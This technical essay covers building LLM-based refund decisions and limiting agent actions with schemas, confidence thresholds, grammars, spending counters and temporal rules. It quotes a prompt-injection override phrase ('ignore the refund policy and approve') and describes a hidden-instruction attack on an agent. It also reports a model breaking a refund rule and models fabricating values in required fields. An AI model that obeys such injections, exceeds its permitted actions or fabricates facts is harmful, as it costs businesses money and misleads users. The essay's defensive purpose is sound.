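Suppose a customer wants a refund for a lamp bought at the shop's physical store but has lost the receipt. The policy requires proof of purchase, and the order record has no entry for the lamp. If the developer has listed only "approve" and "deny", the model must pick one of them, although the right response is to ask for other proof, such as a bank statement. Because the two probabilities add up to one, a probability of 0.80 for "deny" means that the model favors denial over approval, but it doesn't show whether either option fits.

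Required fields create the same problem. According to OpenAI's guide, the model won't omit a required key. If the schema requires a `purchase_date`, the answer will contain one, even if nobody has told the model when the customer bought the lamp.

### Invented values in required fields

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how often models invent such values. Thirteen models answered the same unanswerable questions in three formats. In one test, the model saw a social media post with 12,400 likes but no visible replies, and had to describe how people had reacted. It answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient_evidence" or an empty value in every field, or in JSON that required a concrete value everywhere. The table shows how often some of the models described reactions they had never seen, in percent:

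| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

Ten of the thirteen models reached 100 percent in the last column. Opus stayed low there mainly because it broke the format in 39 of 53 attempts, which a strict mask would have prevented. All of these models now have successors, so the exact rates are of limited use. But GPT-5.5 went from almost no invention to constant invention on the same input when only the format changed.

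A second test used support tickets for phone calls without transcripts. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a list and invented one for all 20 tickets. For example, it chose "frustrated" when the ticket had high priority and the customer had called three times before. The schema also required a customer quote as free text, and in that field GPT-5.5 wrote that no quote was available. A closed list allows an answer like that only if the developer includes it as an option. When the tickets included a transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly.

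Instructions are a weak defense against invented answers. Telling models not to infer the mood cut invented answers in prose from 39 to 4 percent, but when the output had required fields, the instruction made no difference for four of the six models Usman tested.

A minimum list length has a similar effect. In *Padding to k*, Paudel (2026) asked models to list the requests in a document and showed them a schema that called for at least three or five entries. When a document had fewer requests than that, models added entries to about a third of the lists that they otherwise got exactly right. One model listed as a request a sentence saying that the accounting group knew the answer would be a guess. A shop that requires two policy clauses to support every denial could get one relevant clause and one irrelevant one.

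The remedy for a single field is to allow an empty value. OpenAI requires every field to be present, but a reply in the forum thread *API rejects valid JSON schema* quotes the company's documentation on how to get around this. The developer lets the field be either its normal type or null, which is JSON's marker for a missing value:

```json
"purchase_date": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
```

### Complete and exclusive options

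A list of options is complete if every possible request fits at least one of them, and exclusive if no request fits more than one. "Approve", "deny" and "escalate" form a complete list only if the description of "escalate" covers missing receipts, unknown orders and messages that aren't about refunds.

When two options overlap, the model may split its probability between them. Suppose the shop adds "ask_manager" alongside "escalate", and the model gives 0.40 to "deny" and 0.30 to each of the other two. The shop would refuse the refund because "deny" is the most probable option, even though the model gave a total probability of 0.60 to having a person look at the case. The shop can avoid this by merging the two options or defining them to cover different cases.

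*Lost in the Fallback* (2026) distinguishes two equivalent ways to describe an option for everything else. The developer can list the cases that belong there or define it as whatever the other options don't cover. The second description leaves no case out, but it may put the option at a disadvantage, according to *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026). In the first version of that paper's test, one option's description was just "none of the above applies", and the models tended to prefer whichever option had the more specific description. For two of the models, this preference disappeared once both descriptions were similarly detailed. A safe wording for "escalate" therefore names the common cases first and ends with "or any other case that the policy doesn't settle".

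### Labels and descriptions

Each option usually has a short label, such as "escalate", and a longer description that contains the rule. Azizi and colleagues tested whether the label or the description determines the answer, using four small open decision models and several ordinary language models.

In the main test, models had to sort support tickets into "escalate" and "hold". Only the descriptions of these options gave the rule, for example that a ticket belongs under "escalate" if the customer has the Enterprise plan and wants a refund. One of the decision models, LAYA-TD, sorted 74.2 percent of 3,500 tickets correctly. When the researchers renamed the options "A" and "B" and left the descriptions alone, it sorted 89.3 percent correctly. With the same change, the language model Qwen2.5-7B improved from 78.9 to 90.9 percent.

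On ordinary classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, deleting every description made no real difference to LAYA-TD. Putting each description under the wrong label reduced accuracy from 84.9 to 13.6 percent, so the model was following the labels.

The cause was a single expression in the software, which wrote each option into the model's input as the label followed by the description. Another model, VON, receives only the descriptions, and changing the labels never changed its answers. Azizi and colleagues eliminated the effect in LAYA by removing the labels from its input and produced it in VON by adding them, without changing either model's weights.

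They didn't test Jev, but they cite an earlier study by Sun and colleagues in which renaming the options changed Jev's answers. A shop can check its own service by making one call with the options "approve", "deny" and "escalate" and another with "A", "B" and "C", keeping the descriptions the same. If the probabilities differ by more than they do between two identical calls, the labels are influencing the decision.

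Letters help when the shop's rule differs from the everyday meaning of the words, for instance if "approve" applies only to unopened goods. But they lowered LAYA-TD's score by about 5 points on the classification tasks, where the labels are a good guide. On the support tickets, replacing the labels raised the score by 15.1 points, while telling the model to ignore them raised it by only 1.4.

The wording of yes-or-no questions also matters. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of a question, all four decision models returned almost the same probability as they had for the original. Because the added words reversed the correct answer, each model's accuracy fell below 40 percent. "Is the item damaged?" is therefore a safer question than "Is it false that the item is intact?"

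### An option to abstain

A model may need to abstain because none of the options fits or because it can't tell which one does. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses separate instructions for these cases, one to abstain if unsure and one to abstain if none of the choices is correct. The refund service can turn the same distinction into two options. The program would respond to "missing_information" by asking the customer for proof of purchase, and to "not_a_refund_request" by forwarding the message to the general inbox. That leaves "escalate" for cases that need a person's judgment.

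Offering such an option doesn't ensure that the model will use it. Usman also ran five open models with an enforced mask that permitted "insufficient_evidence". In 203 attempts, the models never chose that value in the three fields that described people's reactions. They chose it 12 times in a fourth field, about how controversial the post was, so the mask wasn't blocking it.

Jev does better on a more ordinary task. Deußer and colleagues had it sort users' requests into 150 categories plus one for anything out of scope. Jev recognized 77.6 percent of the out-of-scope requests but wrongly put the rest into one of the 150 categories. Of the requests it labeled out of scope, 94.1 percent were labeled correctly.

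A separate question about missing information provides a second check. *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open models called JevK5. Each model first chose between two answers and "unable to answer", then answered yes or no to whether the question was answerable. The two results conflicted in 37 percent of cases for the smallest model and 17 percent for the largest. In 25 percent of cases, the middle model chose an answer but then answered that the question was unanswerable, and in 4 percent the reverse happened.

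For the refund service, the extra question could be "Does the request include proof of purchase?" If the answer is no and the main decision is still "approve", the program should hand off the case. If the proof would be an attachment or an order number, ordinary code can check for it, which is more reliable than asking the model either question.

### Testing the options in a different order

The order of the options affects a model's decision, although it shouldn't. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on two versions of Jev, twelve open models built to imitate it, and six language models. The main set had 1,700 difficult exam questions (1,200 on graduate-level knowledge and 500 on law), with 4 to 32 options each. Each model answered every question with the options in their original order, in reverse and in six random orders. As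 a control, each model also answered every question eight times with the options in their original order.

Jev's accuracy stayed near 50 percent and varied by less than two points between different orders of the options, but its individual answers were much less stable. When the researchers reversed the options, Jev 1.14 lost 113 correct answers and gained 120 others, so its total score rose by 7. Another 176 answers changed from one wrong option to another.

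The table shows how many of the initially correct answers were wrong in at least one of the seven later requests, in percent. It includes two smaller sets of questions:

| Questions | Options | Jev 1.13, same order | Jev 1.13, reordered | Jev 1.14, same order | Jev 1.14, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | 4–32 | 9.2 | 27.0 | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8–10 | 1.1 | 8.7 | 2.7 | 10.2 |
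| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 4.1 | 16.4 | 7.1 | 22.1 |

On the main set, four of the six language models lost between 11 and 24 percent of their correct answers in the reordered versions. The other two, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash, did worse than Jev, losing 36 and 48 percent. The imitations lost between 23 and 64 percent, although they hardly ever changed an answer when the order stayed the same. Getting the same answer when repeating an identical request is therefore no evidence that the answer is robust.

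Taking the most frequent of the eight answers raised Jev's accuracy by only about one point. Even when all eight agreed, which happened for 58 to 59 percent of the questions, the shared answer was wrong more than a third of the time.

Most refund requests are easier than these exam questions, and the losses were much smaller on questions that were easier for Jev, so reordering the options should change fewer of the shop's decisions. Three options have only six possible orders, so a developer can test all of them. Running 300 old requests in all six orders would cost about 5 cents at Jev's prices. The developer should count how many decisions change, because many can change without affecting overall accuracy. Requests whose decision depends on the order are good candidates for staff review, and if there are many of them, the option descriptions probably overlap.

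### Calibration and selective prediction

If a model is calibrated, about 90 of every 100 refund decisions with a probability of 0.90 are correct. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which sorts the answers into B groups by probability and averages the gap between probability and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total, acc_b is the share of correct answers in the group, and conf_b is its average stated probability. An error of 0 is perfect.

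Deußer and colleagues used 15 groups and found an error of 0.028 for Jev, over 279,925 answers to multiple-choice questions from 22 datasets. The error was 0.063 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.208 for Gemma-4-E4B. Gemma's answers had an average probability of 0.94, but 73 percent of them were right. Jev's advantage over Qwen came mainly from a few large multilingual datasets. When every dataset was weighted equally and yes-or-no questions were included, their errors were nearly equal, at 0.074 and 0.075.

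Jev's calibration error also varied widely between tasks. It was below 0.02 on some datasets, but 0.28 when Jev had to name the emotion in a short text. Jev was worst calibrated where it was least accurate, and nearly always overconfident there. A shop therefore can't assume from Jev's average error that it is well calibrated on refunds.

A model can be well calibrated without making good decisions. If 70 percent of past requests deserved approval, a model that gave "approve" a probability of 0.70 every time would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't help find the doubtful cases because it would rate every request the same.

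Selective prediction is meant to find those cases. The program acts only on the more confident answers and passes the rest to someone else. The share it acts on is called the coverage. On bank customers' messages, Jev was right 79.7 percent of the time overall and 96.3 percent of the time on the more confident half. On the emotion task, the figures were 58.5 and 73.3 percent. Qwen reached 94.5 percent on its more confident half of the bank messages, so an ordinary open model can do this nearly as well.

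### Why 0.5 is often the wrong threshold

The obvious rule for a yes-or-no question, counting any probability above 0.5 as a yes, can work badly. Deußer and colleagues tested it on prompt injection, in which a message contains instructions meant to hijack the model, such as "ignore the refund policy and approve". They asked Jev whether each of 116 messages was an attack. With a threshold of 0.5, precision was perfect, so every message Jev flagged was an attack. But recall, the share of attacks that it flagged, was only 50 percent. Jev's accuracy of 74.1 percent corresponds to 30 errors, all of them missed attacks, so it caught 30 attacks and missed 30.

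Jev's probabilities contained more information than this rule used. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless message, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Jev's AUROC was 0.982, so many of the missed attacks must have had probabilities below 0.5 but above those of nearly all harmless messages. A lower threshold would have caught them with few false alarms.

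Sometimes the threshold for a yes has to be raised. When Jev checked contracts for eight kinds of unfair clause, it answered yes far too often because it judged each kind separately and most are rare. Deußer and colleagues chose new thresholds using 1,000 other examples, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.50 to 0.75. For detecting attempts to make a chatbot break its rules, the best threshold was 0.85, and F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.83.

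Changing the threshold can't correct a poor ranking. On the question of whether a clause is void under German law, Jev's AUROC was 0.784, and no other threshold did better than 0.5. Tuned thresholds also don't always improve results on new data. Qwen's score for the chatbot attacks dropped slightly after tuning.

### Whether the probabilities agree with each other

A program that uses several probabilities relies on them being consistent. If the probability of "the item is damaged" is 0.70, the probability of "the item is not damaged" should be 0.30. Li, He and Li (2026) checked this in *Beyond Calibration* on 160 cases, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. They asked Jev whether each label was right, whether it was wrong, and which of the three applied.

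Across 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between identical requests would explain. When asked about the three labels one at a time, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average. The probability it gave a label in a yes-or-no question differed by 0.09 from the probability it gave the same label in a multiple-choice question.

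Qwen3.8-27B was less consistent when the researchers read its first-token probabilities. The probabilities it gave a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.293, and in 196 of the 480 pairs it answered no to both. When Qwen wrote its probabilities out as numbers, the gap was only 0.122, so part of the inconsistency comes from how the probabilities are read.

Jev was least consistent when it was uncertain. The average gap was 0.142 for pairs in which it gave the statement a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 for pairs in which that probability was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Even a gap of 0.018 matters to a shop that wants no more than a 5 percent chance of error.

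Li and colleagues advise against mixing question forms in one rule. If the shop set its threshold using the multiple-choice question, it shouldn't apply that threshold to the yes-or-no question "Should the shop approve this refund?" If exactly one of three decisions is right, the shop should ask one question with three options, because the probabilities of those options always add up to one.

The inconsistency can also be useful. Liu and colleagues asked the JevK5 models whether a response contained made-up content, then asked whether it was factually correct. The gap between the two answers predicted wrong decisions with an AUROC of 0.91. Asking a second, opposite question is therefore a way to find doubtful cases with little extra compute, at least for these models.

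### When to act without review

The right threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. Let p be the probability that the model's decision is right, E the cost of a wrong decision and R the cost of having someone review the case. Assume that p is calibrated and that the reviewer is always right. Acting without review then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E, and a review costs R. The program should act when

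(1 − p) × E < R

which is the same as

p > 1 − R/E

If a review costs 5 euros and an error costs 100, the threshold is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. Acting at p = 0.90 would cost 10 euros on average, so the review is worth paying for, but at p = 0.98 the average falls to 2 euros and it is not. If a review costs as much as an error, the program should never request a review.

Approval and denial need different thresholds when their errors cost different amounts. A wrong approval of the 45-euro headphones costs the shop 45 euros, so the approval threshold is 1 − 5/45, or about 0.89. A wrong denial might cost 100 euros in complaints and lost business, which gives a denial threshold of 0.95. For a 500-euro camera, the approval threshold would be 0.99. The program can calculate the threshold for each request from the item's price.

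Reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer is wrong with probability e, the expected cost of a review is R + e × E, and the threshold drops to 1 − e − R/E. With e at 2 percent and the original costs, the threshold is 0.93.

The formula uses the probability of the chosen option, not the confidence value that Jev also returns. With three options, a probability of 0.95 corresponds to a confidence value of 0.925. A program that compared the confidence value with 0.95 would therefore require a probability of about 0.967 and send too many cases to review.

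The shop should also check the threshold against old cases with known answers. This takes many cases because errors above a good threshold are rare. If 5 percent of decisions above the threshold were wrong, a sample of 59 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. The shop therefore needs roughly 60 decisions above the threshold, all correct, before it can reasonably rule out an error rate of 5 percent, and more if it finds any errors.

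### Handing doubtful cases to a slower model

The reviewer can also be a model that reasons before it answers. A thousand tokens of reasoning cost a few cents at most, so R/E is close to zero and the threshold is roughly 1 − e. The program should therefore hand off a case whenever the fast model is more likely to be wrong than the slow one. Here e is the slow model's error rate on doubtful cases, which is probably higher than its average error rate. If 10 percent of requests go to a model that takes 25 seconds, the average response time is 0.36 + 0.10 × 25, or about 2.9 seconds, although nine in ten customers wait less than half a second.

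*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on comparisons of two AI-written answers. Jev chose which answer was better, and GPT-6 decided instead when Jev's confidence was below a threshold fixed in advance. On 1,610 new pairs, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41 percent as much. In a further test on two new kinds of task, it was exactly as accurate as GPT-6. It worked less well on pairs in which the worse answer had the more appealing style, and on prose with no reference answer.

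In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), the share of cases handed off to the slower model varied widely. On one set of comparisons, handing off 10 percent of cases gave 90.7 percent accuracy at 15 percent of the cost of using Claude Opus alone, which scored 91.7 percent. On another set, the threshold sent 60 percent of cases to Opus, and the combination reached 92.3 percent, against 94.4 percent for Opus alone. On a third, the threshold chosen during development handed off no cases. The paper concludes that a developer needs a few hundred labeled cases from the actual task to set the threshold.

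### Errors that confidence doesn't reveal

Handing off uncertain decisions works only if the fast model is less confident when it is wrong. Yang and colleagues tested this on the logs of users joining and leaving projects, where Jev often missed later updates. They measured AUROC again, this time as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.83 for Jev's own errors on the logs and 0.94 on the real decision questions. A confidence threshold can therefore catch most of these errors without sending every decision to review.

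When the error came from an outdated summary in the input, the AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance. For users with only two updates it was 0.26, so Jev was usually more confident when it followed the outdated summary than when it answered correctly. Changing the threshold doesn't help when the ranking is reversed. Azizi and colleagues saw the same reversal when an option's label contradicted its description. LAYA-TD's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.24, so a threshold would have tended to send correct answers to review and act on wrong ones.

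Yang and colleagues also added an option for questions that couldn't be settled reliably and should go to a stronger model, and told Jev to choose it when unsure. Jev chose it for 1.6 percent of the 738 real questions, and for only 3 of the 40 that it got wrong without the option. Accuracy on the remaining questions was 94.5 percent, no better than without the option. Jev's probabilities were a better guide to its errors than its own choice to hand off, since handing off the same number of questions by lowest confidence gave 95.5 percent accuracy on the rest.

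Training can make the hand-off option more useful. The researchers trained a model on some questions, tested it on others, and taught new versions of the model to hand off the ones it got wrong. For the open model Kev-4B, this raised the share of errors handed off from 23 to 47 percent. A threshold on the original model did slightly better when the developers had labeled data from the same task. Without such data, the trained option was the safer choice. On biomedical questions, a threshold carried over from other tasks caught only 2 percent of one model's errors, while the trained option caught 71 percent.

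Neither method solved the problem of outdated summaries. After training, the models handed off only 3 to 9 percent of the errors that the summaries caused, so even a confidence threshold of 0.99 might not stop a second refund based on an outdated summary. The program should read the refund status from the database immediately before each decision. If it has to rely on a summary that a model wrote earlier, it should send the case to a model that can reason through the original records, however confident the fast model is. Staff should also review a random sample of confident decisions, because these errors will seldom appear among the low-confidence ones.

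## Limiting an agent's actions, and the harm that remains possible

A confidence threshold can't stop a wrong refund that the model approves with high confidence. The shop can also limit the damage beforehand by restricting what the model can do. If the grammar for a refund call allows amounts only up to 50 euros, the model can't produce a call for 5,000 euros, even when its confidence in the refund is high.

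### Forbidden actions outside the grammar

Louf, in *The control layer for AI*, presents constrained decoding as a safety measure. Louf heads .txt, the company behind Outlines, so the argument also promotes the company's product. A prompt that forbids refunds over 500 dollars creates what Louf calls a "will not", because the model usually obeys it. A mask that allows only amounts from 0 to 500 creates a "cannot", because no permitted sequence of tokens expresses a larger refund.

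The difference grows with the number of requests. If the prompt leaves a probability ε that the model breaks the rule on any one request, and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one violation in n requests is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε, the probability of a forbidden refund on each request, is one in a thousand, then the probability of at least one forbidden refund in a thousand requests is 63 percent. An exact mask reduces both probabilities to zero.

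*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how prompts can fail to limit an agent's actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to send refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to PayPal, and the model tried to send it there.

Louf also applies the argument to agents. Developers commonly run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. Louf considers sandboxes necessary but not sufficient, since an agent can still misuse the tools inside one. For example, an agent might read a public bug report containing hidden instructions to fetch files from a private code repository. If the agent's grammar contains no tool for private repositories, the attack fails even if nobody detects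 it. Security staff can also read the list of permitted actions before release and compare it with the previous version, which they can't do with a model's tendencies.

### What the argument depends on

The mask protects the shop only if every route to a payment passes through it. An agent with a restricted refund tool and an unrestricted command line might use the command line to contact the payment service directly. Ordinary engineering decisions can create such gaps. In NVIDIA's *Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026), models wrote commands in Bash, a language for controlling a computer through text. The program applied a grammar to the first attempt and checked the result with a parser. If the parser found an error, the model tried again without the grammar. Retrying this way made sense in a test of reliability, but it allowed the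 second attempt to contain any command.

The software that carries out the action must also enforce the limits, because some providers' libraries drop numeric limits from a schema and decoding engines have bugs. Such a fault could let a model request a refund of 5,000 euros. The request fails if the payment service rejects every refund above 50 euros, but the shop can lose the money if the service accepts any amount.

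Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, state similar conditions for a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. They wrote its rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the program allows only calls that the rules permit. The agent therefore can't cause a forbidden change, provided that every consequential call passes through the check and the recorded facts match reality. The agent never writes the rules or the records of approval. Schemas must likewise come from a trusted party, because a model can't refuse a harmful request if the schema leaves no room for refusal.

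### Permitted actions that are wrong in context

A 50-euro limit on refunds still allows a 45-euro refund for a two-year-old pair of headphones. It also allows a refund for the wrong one of a customer's three orders, even if the grammar lists only real orders.

A grammar can look strict and still allow a wide range of commands. NVIDIA's grammar for the search command `grep`, for example, lists the command's options but accepts almost any file path. Across 13 small models and 299 tasks, constraining the output with such grammars raised the average pass rate from 62.5 to 75.2 percent, and Qwen3-0.6B improved from 16.7 to 59.2 percent. These figures measure whether the commands did the job. NVIDIA warns that following the grammar doesn't guarantee that a command is safe, since a valid command can still delete far more than the user intended.

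*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) turned web services' published specifications into masks. The 395 main tasks used Asana, Slack and two Google services, and a call counted as correct only if it matched the expected request. Without a mask, 31 percent of full calls used a combination of address and method that didn't exist. The mask eliminated both these combinations and illegal arguments.

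Masking raised average correctness from 13 to 28 percent when the models wrote the whole call, and from 26 to 57 percent when they were given the right address and supplied only the arguments. About 81 percent of the masked full calls could run. Roughly half of these calls would therefore have been formally valid and run without matching the task.

The models, such as Llama 3.1 and Code Llama, are old, and current ones should choose better. On 28 tasks from real programs, the mask raised average correctness, but 6 of 23 models got worse at writing full calls. The prototype slowed generation from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10. Faster engines would largely avoid this slowdown.

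### Harmful text in a permitted field

Suppose the refund call includes a message to the customer. A customer reports that the headphones' battery has swollen, and the model approves the refund but writes that the headphones are safe to keep charging. The refund is the right decision and the call fits the grammar, but a customer who follows the message could start a fire. Limiting the message's length wouldn't prevent this, because the dangerous sentence is short.

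Checks on tool calls miss this harm too. Sankar and colleagues tested their system against attacks on agents in customer service and travel. Attacks whose harm lay in the reply itself succeeded in 30.2 percent of episodes with the check and 41.0 percent without it.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) explains why no exact rule can prevent all the remaining harm. Software can compare an amount with a limit, but whether an email contains personal data depends on its meaning, so the program has to rely on a judge that sometimes makes mistakes. A stricter threshold lets through fewer harmful messages but blocks more harmless ones. The information available to the judge determines the best possible trade-off between these errors, and combining several rules based on the same information can't improve on it.

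The shop can avoid much of the problem by having the model choose from a list of prepared messages, with the amount and order number filled in from the database. If the shop needs free text, a separate reviewer should read the messages that give advice or make promises.

### Permitted refunds that add up to a large loss

A limit of 50 euros per refund doesn't limit the total. A thousand refunds of 50 euros each cost the shop 50,000 euros, and every call satisfies the grammar because the mask doesn't take earlier refunds into account. A fraudster with many accounts, a mistake in the policy text, or an agent stuck in a loop might cause this.

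According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), many existing safeguards share a weakness, which is that they inspect only the pending call and perhaps a flag set earlier in the session. A typical example is a rule that blocks a transfer above a certain amount.

A cumulative limit needs a counter. In Ray's version, the program keeps one counter for each recipient and day, and permits a new payment v only if

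spent + v ≤ c

where c is the daily cap. With a cap of 200 euros, a customer can receive four refunds of 50, and the program blocks the fifth because 200 + 50 is more than 200.

The same loss is still possible, because 250 customer accounts at 200 euros each again add up to 50,000 euros in a day. The shop therefore also needs a cap across all customers, say 2,000 euros a day, after which staff approve each refund. That cap limits the automated daily loss whatever the cause, although it will also delay refunds to honest customers on a busy day.

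The counter has to work when requests arrive together. Suppose a customer has received 150 euros and two requests for 50 reach the program at the same moment. If the program checks both requests before updating the counter, it approves both, and the total becomes 250. The program in the LeanGuard study prevents this by recording a reservation before it runs the tool, so it checks the second request against a total of 200 euros. If the payment service doesn't respond, the program keeps the reservation, because the payment may have gone through.

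Some combinations of actions are harmful even though no sum is involved. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads sensitive local data and then sends something over the network. The user may have permitted each action separately, but together they can leak the data. A rule against this has to depend on what the agent has already read.

### Constraints that change with the state

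The simplest way to make the constraint depend on the current state is to use a new grammar for each call. Before the shop has checked a customer's identity, the agent's options might be "check_identity", "ask_customer" and "escalate". Once the check succeeds, the program adds "refund" to the list for the next call. The program can limit amounts in the same way. If the customer has already received 170 euros of a 200-euro daily limit, the new grammar allows a refund of at most 30 euros.

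Louf describes such a rule for programming agents, in which the tool for saving a change accepts only a file that has passed its tests. *From Valid Output to Bounded Actions*, ai-PULSE's summary of a talk by Louf, extends the idea to contracts that evolve with the agent, removing some tools and narrowing the arguments others accept as circumstances change.

Some constraints have to change while the model is writing. Zhang and colleagues' decode-time grammars, which add real column names to database queries, also work for other tools. In one example, a model writes commands for Git, a tool that keeps versions of a program in separate branches. The grammar for switching branches lists only the current ones, so it includes a new branch only after the command that creates it has run. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the number of possible names is unlimited, no finite set of grammars with fixed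 lists of names can allow every declared name and block every undeclared one. The software must therefore compute the list during generation.

Their system has a default that would be dangerous in a refund service. When it finds no valid names for a position, it can fall back to a looser grammar so that the model can continue. This may be reasonable for program code, since a compiler will later catch a bad name. But if the shop's database returned an empty list of orders, the same default would let the model write any order number. When the list is empty, the refund grammar should offer only "escalate".

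Updating a grammar partway through a text can take time, because the parser may have to reread the earlier text under the new rules. Hua and colleagues avoid this by keeping the parser's earlier results and recomputing only what the new rules change. With their method, the typical update delay was less than a tenth of the delay with the best method that starts over.

However, it supports adding rules but not removing them. It could make a refund tool available once an identity check succeeds, but the engine would have to rebuild its state to withdraw the tool if the customer then cancelled the request. An agent that makes a separate call for each step avoids this problem because the program can send a new grammar with each call.

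Zhang and colleagues also find that a growing list of names can't, in general, express rules about values that change, such as a running total. A separate program has to keep the total and supply the resulting limit to the grammar, so the refund counter belongs in the shop's database.

### Rules about the order of actions

A temporal rule restricts the sequence or timing of actions, such as "check the customer's identity before opening an order". An automaton can enforce this rule with two states, "not checked" and "checked", where only "checked" has an edge for opening an order. It works like the automaton for the three refund words, but reads actions instead of letters. *Agentproof* (2026) examined 15 practical safety policies for agents and found that small automata of this kind could monitor all of them.

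Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, enforces such rules while the model generates a tool call. For opening an order, the rule requires that the agent has already looked up the customer by email, that the lookup succeeded, and that the order belongs to this customer. The system works in four steps:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments in a fixed format.
2. The system reads the facts it needs from the shop's records.
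3. A solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, checks whether the call would break a rule.
4. If it would, the system discards the call and the model writes another. After too many attempts, the system returns an error instead.

With an open model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the tool call and continue from there. Commercial providers don't release the token probabilities this needs, so with their models Agent-C has to resend the whole request. Agent-C therefore combines constrained decoding with retries, and its results don't measure the effect of masking alone.

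On simulated shop and airline tasks, the share of runs that followed every rule rose from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. Both reached 100 percent by design, because the system blocks every call that breaks an encoded rule. The share of tasks completed within the rules is more informative. It rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5, so the rules didn't prevent useful work overall. Refusing a bad call sometimes led the model to a good one. Both models are now old, and newer ones may break fewer rules without this system.

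Other systems apply temporal rules at different points. *VIGIL* (2026) checks an agent's whole action history, to cover conditions that a rule about a single request can't express. *ActPlane* (2026) works in the operating system, where a rule can block an action until a program's tests have passed.

Checking actions before they run can't enforce every temporal rule. Ray's example is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the agent proposes a payment, the program can't yet check whether a confirmation will follow. Allowing the payment risks a violation that the program can't undo, while blocking it also stops agents that would have confirmed. The shop can instead enforce a related rule that blocks any new refund while an earlier one is unconfirmed, which limits the number of unconfirmed refunds to one.

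Robots need similar rules for their movements, such as keeping a cup upright until it reaches the table. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) expresses instructions in signal temporal logic, which can describe how measured quantities such as angle and distance change over time. The system enforces the rules during movement, monitors the result and replans if necessary. It completed the task safely in 80 percent of 49 combinations of tasks and constraints. A complete guarantee is harder for physical actions, because a robot can drop the cup even when the command was correct.

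*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) takes a softer approach than a mask. It changes the probabilities a robot's model gives to its possible actions only as much as needed to reach a chosen level of compliance with the rules.

### When the recorded state is wrong

A state-dependent constraint is only as reliable as the records it uses. An outdated refund status can lead to a second payment, just as an outdated summary can. If the database instead wrongly shows a refund, the grammar excludes the refund tool, and the model may choose "deny" because no better option is available. This error is harder to notice because the log shows an ordinary refusal, with no sign that a bad record caused it.

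Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume in their proof that records are accurate. The solver in Agent-C likewise relies on functions that the tools' developers write to read the current state. If one of these functions returns the wrong payment method, the system will correctly apply the rule to false information.

The program also has to control where facts come from. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, accepts facts only from actual tool results and the user's own messages. LeanGuard is stricter about text inside tool results. For example, a note in an order record saying that the customer agreed to an exchange doesn't count as agreement. The customer has to confirm the exact action, and each confirmation works only once. Confirmations in NOMOS are also single-use, so retrying a failed write requires new approval.

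These precautions reduce the problem but don't remove it. In one set of LeanGuard tests, a separate model served as the confirmation screen, and an audit found that it had recorded some confirmations incorrectly. The proof doesn't cover this step, because a model again has to interpret the conversation to turn it into a yes or no.

A program that checks an agent's actions needs a rule for missing data. Suppose the shop permits a refund if the order is "not already refunded", and the database returns no answer. Careless code might assume the order hasn't been refunded and permit the refund. Sankar and colleagues' program distinguishes a false condition from one it couldn't evaluate, and blocks the call in the second case.

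The records used to build the grammar can also be outdated by the time of the payment. If the model reasons for 25 seconds after the software builds the grammar, another program may pay the refund in the meantime. The payment service should read the status again just before it pays.

### Comparison with checks at execution

A permission check decides whether the agent may perform an action. Like a validator, it acts after the model has written the request. The table compares both with masks, assuming that the mask is exact and the records are correct:

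| Problem | Fixed mask | Mask built from current state | Check at execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed request | Prevents it | Prevents it | Rejects it |
| Refund above 50 euros | Prevents it | Prevents it | Rejects it |
| Another customer's order | No effect | Prevents it | Rejects it |
| Daily total above the cap | No effect | Prevents it unless the total changes before payment | Rejects it if the program reserves amounts |
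| Excessive refund from a program without a mask | No effect | No effect | Rejects it |
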